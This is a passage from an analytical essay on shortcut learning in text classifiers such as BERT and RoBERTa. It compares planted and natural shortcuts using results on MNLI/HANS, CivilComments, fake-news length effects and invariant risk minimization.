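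| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | contradiction | 8.05 | 1.6% | 10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | contradiction | 10.01 | 1.0% | 7.4 | neither |

Ravuru and Srivastava use the last row to argue that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model exploits it. The conclusion is right, but this row is poor evidence for it. BERT's probability fell by 7.4 points, almost as much as for negation. The negation test had 421 edited texts, but this one had only 27, too few to establish much about whether BERT exploits the correlation.

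The comparison between the two models is better evidence, because both were given the same edited texts. Removing the pattern in the fourth row clearly affected BERT (*t* = −3.13) and had practically no effect on RoBERTa (*t* = −0.11). The correlation in MNLI was the same for both models, so it can't explain why only BERT relied on the pattern. RoBERTa does use the broader negation pattern in the second row, though.

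On sentiment data, where no pattern passed, the system had selected words like "excellent" and "stupid", with average odds ratios of about 5. It could test five patterns on one dataset and eight on another. The edits changed BERT's probabilities by less than a point. BERT may still use the word "excellent", because the edits had to preserve the sentiment, so the edited reviews still contained praise that BERT recognised. The test measures whether a feature matters beyond what it contributes to the meaning, which is the right thing to measure for a shortcut.

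The system doesn't always separate shortcuts from evidence. On CivilComments it confirmed all ten of its patterns for both models, and the one with the largest effect was derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid", which most people would call good evidence of toxicity. Six of the other patterns contain identity terms, and they cover six of the eight identities even though the system had no access to the identity labels. Their measured effects of 43 to 52 points are probably too high, because an edit that removes an identity term can also remove an insult. In a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time, nine of the ten still passed for BERT.

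A reviewer checked 100 of the edited texts by hand and found that 94 kept their label and 98 had lost the pattern, so careless editing is unlikely to explain the results. A bigger limitation is that each pattern must be written as code, so the system cannot look for style or subject matter, the planted shortcuts that Zhou and colleagues consider most realistic.

Using the patterns in training also improves accuracy. A version of product-of-experts that gives extra weight to rare combinations of pattern and label raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa's by 4.1 points. BERT still scored below chance on two of the three kinds of non-entailment, at 19% and 35%. On CivilComments, using the patterns as groups for Deep Feature Reweighting raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. The published figure for the same method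 with hand-labelled groups is 70.1%.

### Are natural links as strong?

Most natural shortcuts are much weaker than a planted one at full strength. Measured as in the table, "honestly" has an odds ratio for five stars of about 5 at λ = 0.6 and 9 at λ = 0.8. At λ = 1 it is infinite, because every five-star training review contains the word. Only two of the ten MNLI patterns have an odds ratio above 6, and each occurs in less than 2% of contradictions. The most common pattern, sharing more than two words, raises the chance of entailment only from 33% to 39%. For patterns like these, the results at λ = 0.6 are a better guide than the full-strength results that Zhou and colleagues emphasise.

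A feature can also predict the label well but appear in few examples. Dranker, He and Belinkov, in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, call how well the feature predicts the label the strength of the bias, and the share of examples that have the feature its prevalence. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MNLI training pairs that support the word-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule applies to only 0.6% of the training pairs but is right for 89% of those. In most planted data, every text has the clue, though in some texts the clue is the absence of a word.

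The HANS results suggest that tests that plant a word at a realistic strength could underestimate how much a model relies on a natural feature closely related to the task. At λ = 0.8, the Yelp data contain about 380 five-star reviews without "honestly", and BERT's accuracy gap is only 8.5 points. MNLI has a similar number of pairs that contradict the overlap rule, yet BERT follows the rule almost every time on HANS. Partial overlap probably reinforces the rule, since more than half the words match in 39% of entailments. The alternative to the rule is also harder to learn, because the model has to identify who did what to whom.

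Researchers can adjust the strength of a planted shortcut, so a mismatch in strength with natural shortcuts is a flaw in a particular experiment more than in planting itself. Near-perfect links between a feature and a label also occur naturally. In ISOT, a set of English news articles, all the real news comes from Reuters and all the fake news from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, reports that even simple classifiers based on word frequencies get a perfect F1 score on it. Because each label has its own sources, a classifier can get the label right by recognising the source, without judging whether the article is true.

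### Text length in fake news and sarcasm

Haroon mainly studies length as a natural shortcut. In Ax-to-Grind, a set of Urdu news articles, the fake articles average 117 words and the real ones 35, apparently because the real ones are short dispatches. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, reached an F1 of 0.929 on held-out articles after training on this set. On a second set, where both kinds of article average 160 to 170 words, the same model classified 99.7% as fake, although half were real. A model trained on the second set reached an F1 of 0.771 on the first.

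We'd expect this from a model that had learned "long means fake". The paper reports a macro F1 of 0.005 for the collapse, which can't be right, since calling everything fake would give about 0.33. The number fits the F1 for the "real" label alone. The collapse is still clear from the count of predictions.

The evidence that length caused it is weaker. Haroon cut every Ax-to-Grind article to 50 words and retrained the model, and F1 on the same set fell only to 0.922. The small drop could mean that length hardly mattered, or that the model still used the length difference that remained, since the cut left most of the fake articles at 50 words and the real ones shorter. Testing the retrained model on the second set would have been more informative, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

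Length explains the other collapses less well. A model trained on WELFake, another English set, put nearly all the ISOT articles into one class. Fake articles in WELFake average 893 words and real ones 679, but the model received only the first 256 tokens of each, so most articles would have been the same length as input. Haroon also attributes a collapse between tweets and forum posts in sarcasm detection to length. But ironic and sincere tweets have the same average length, so length could not have predicted the label in training. The paper is also inconsistent about that experiment, saying in one place that repeated runs collapsed and in another that a technical error prevented the run.

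Two news collections differ in length, topic, publisher and period, so a drop in accuracy between them doesn't show which difference the model relied on. A planted version would have avoided most of this uncertainty.

### Several shortcuts at once

Zhou and colleagues plant one shortcut at a time, which can make a training method look better than it is. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, plant two shortcuts in the same data and debias BERT against only one, as would happen with a real dataset when some of its shortcuts are unknown.

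In one task, BERT had to decide whether two sentences differed by a synonym or an antonym. It could use two shortcuts, a trigger word and whether the sentences began with the same phrase. The researchers measured how often its predictions agreed with each shortcut, where 0.5 means no influence and 1 means that the model always follows it. Reweighting the training examples lowered the figure for the trigger word from 0.902 to 0.486 but raised the figure for the matching phrase from 0.750 to 0.999. Accuracy on sentences with neither shortcut stayed at about 67%. BERT had replaced one shortcut with the other without getting better at the task, and testing only the trigger word would have made the reweighting look successful.

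Product-of-experts had much the same effect. A third method, confidence regularization, makes the model less certain on examples where the known shortcut is informative. It caused a smaller shift, to 0.825. Both shortcuts were planted, so the experiment also partly addresses the objection by showing that planted tests can include several shortcuts, though few do.

### Do models treat the two alike?

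The most direct test would be to rank the same models on planted and natural shortcuts and compare the rankings. No study has done this for more than a few models or methods. The closest are two comparisons of ordinary training with invariant risk minimization (IRM), a robust training method.

IRM needs training data in two or more parts, called environments, in which the shortcut has different strengths. It minimises the sum, over environments *e*, of

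*R*ₑ(Φ) + *c* · [d*R*ₑ(*w*Φ)/d*w* at *w* = 1]²,

where Φ is the model's output, *R*ₑ is its average loss in environment *e*, and *c* sets the weight of the penalty. The number *w* rescales the output, making the model more or less confident. If a model relies on a token that is right 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, it ought to be less confident in the first and more confident in the second. No single scale suits both, so the penalty is high. A feature that is equally reliable everywhere incurs no penalty.

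Dranker and colleagues found that the advantage of invariant risk minimization (IRM) over ordinary training shrank as the test became more natural. In a toy task where a letter was planted in strings of letters, ordinary training scored 0% when the planted letter always indicated the wrong label, and IRM scored 100%. When tokens were planted in real sentence pairs, BERT scored 79.2% with ordinary training and 83.5% with IRM, compared with 88.9% for a model trained without the tokens. On the natural shortcuts of word overlap and negation, IRM still did better, but its gain was small and varied between runs.

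Grunenwald and colleagues found that IRM far outperformed ordinary training on both planted and natural shortcuts. With planted tokens, it did better in all nine settings, by 7 to 58 points. With gender as the shortcut in biographies, it did better on all ten pairs of professions and raised average accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%.

The studies disagree less than they seem to. Grunenwald and colleagues resampled the biographies to make gender a strong clue and made a quarter of the labels wrong, so the natural shortcut was nearly as dominant as a planted one. In Dranker and colleagues' planted experiment, a model could reach about 90% accuracy from the sentences themselves but only 80% from the planted tokens, so ordinary training had less reason to depend on the tokens. A shortcut's reliability relative to the real evidence seems to matter more than whether someone planted it. If so, the third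 premise is sounder than the second.

Comparing only two training methods is still a weak test, since planted and natural shortcuts would rank them the same way half the time by chance. This also applies to Kasa and colleagues' finding that generative GPT-2 did worse than BERT on both planted styles and CivilComments. Results from different planted tests also sometimes conflict. In *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference*, a generative model ignored a planted prefix at every strength while the discriminative model quickly became biased, the reverse of what Kasa and colleagues found with style.

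Tests of natural shortcuts also rank models and methods differently. In Ravuru and Srivastava's results, RoBERTa with ordinary training scores far higher than BERT on HANS (74.5% against 52.4%) but slightly lower on CivilComments (55.7% against 59.0%). Of the debiasing methods they tested, weighted product-of-experts does best on HANS but has the lowest worst-group accuracy of the six on CivilComments, for both models. A single planted test couldn't predict both rankings, so it makes more sense to ask which natural shortcut a given planted one resembles.
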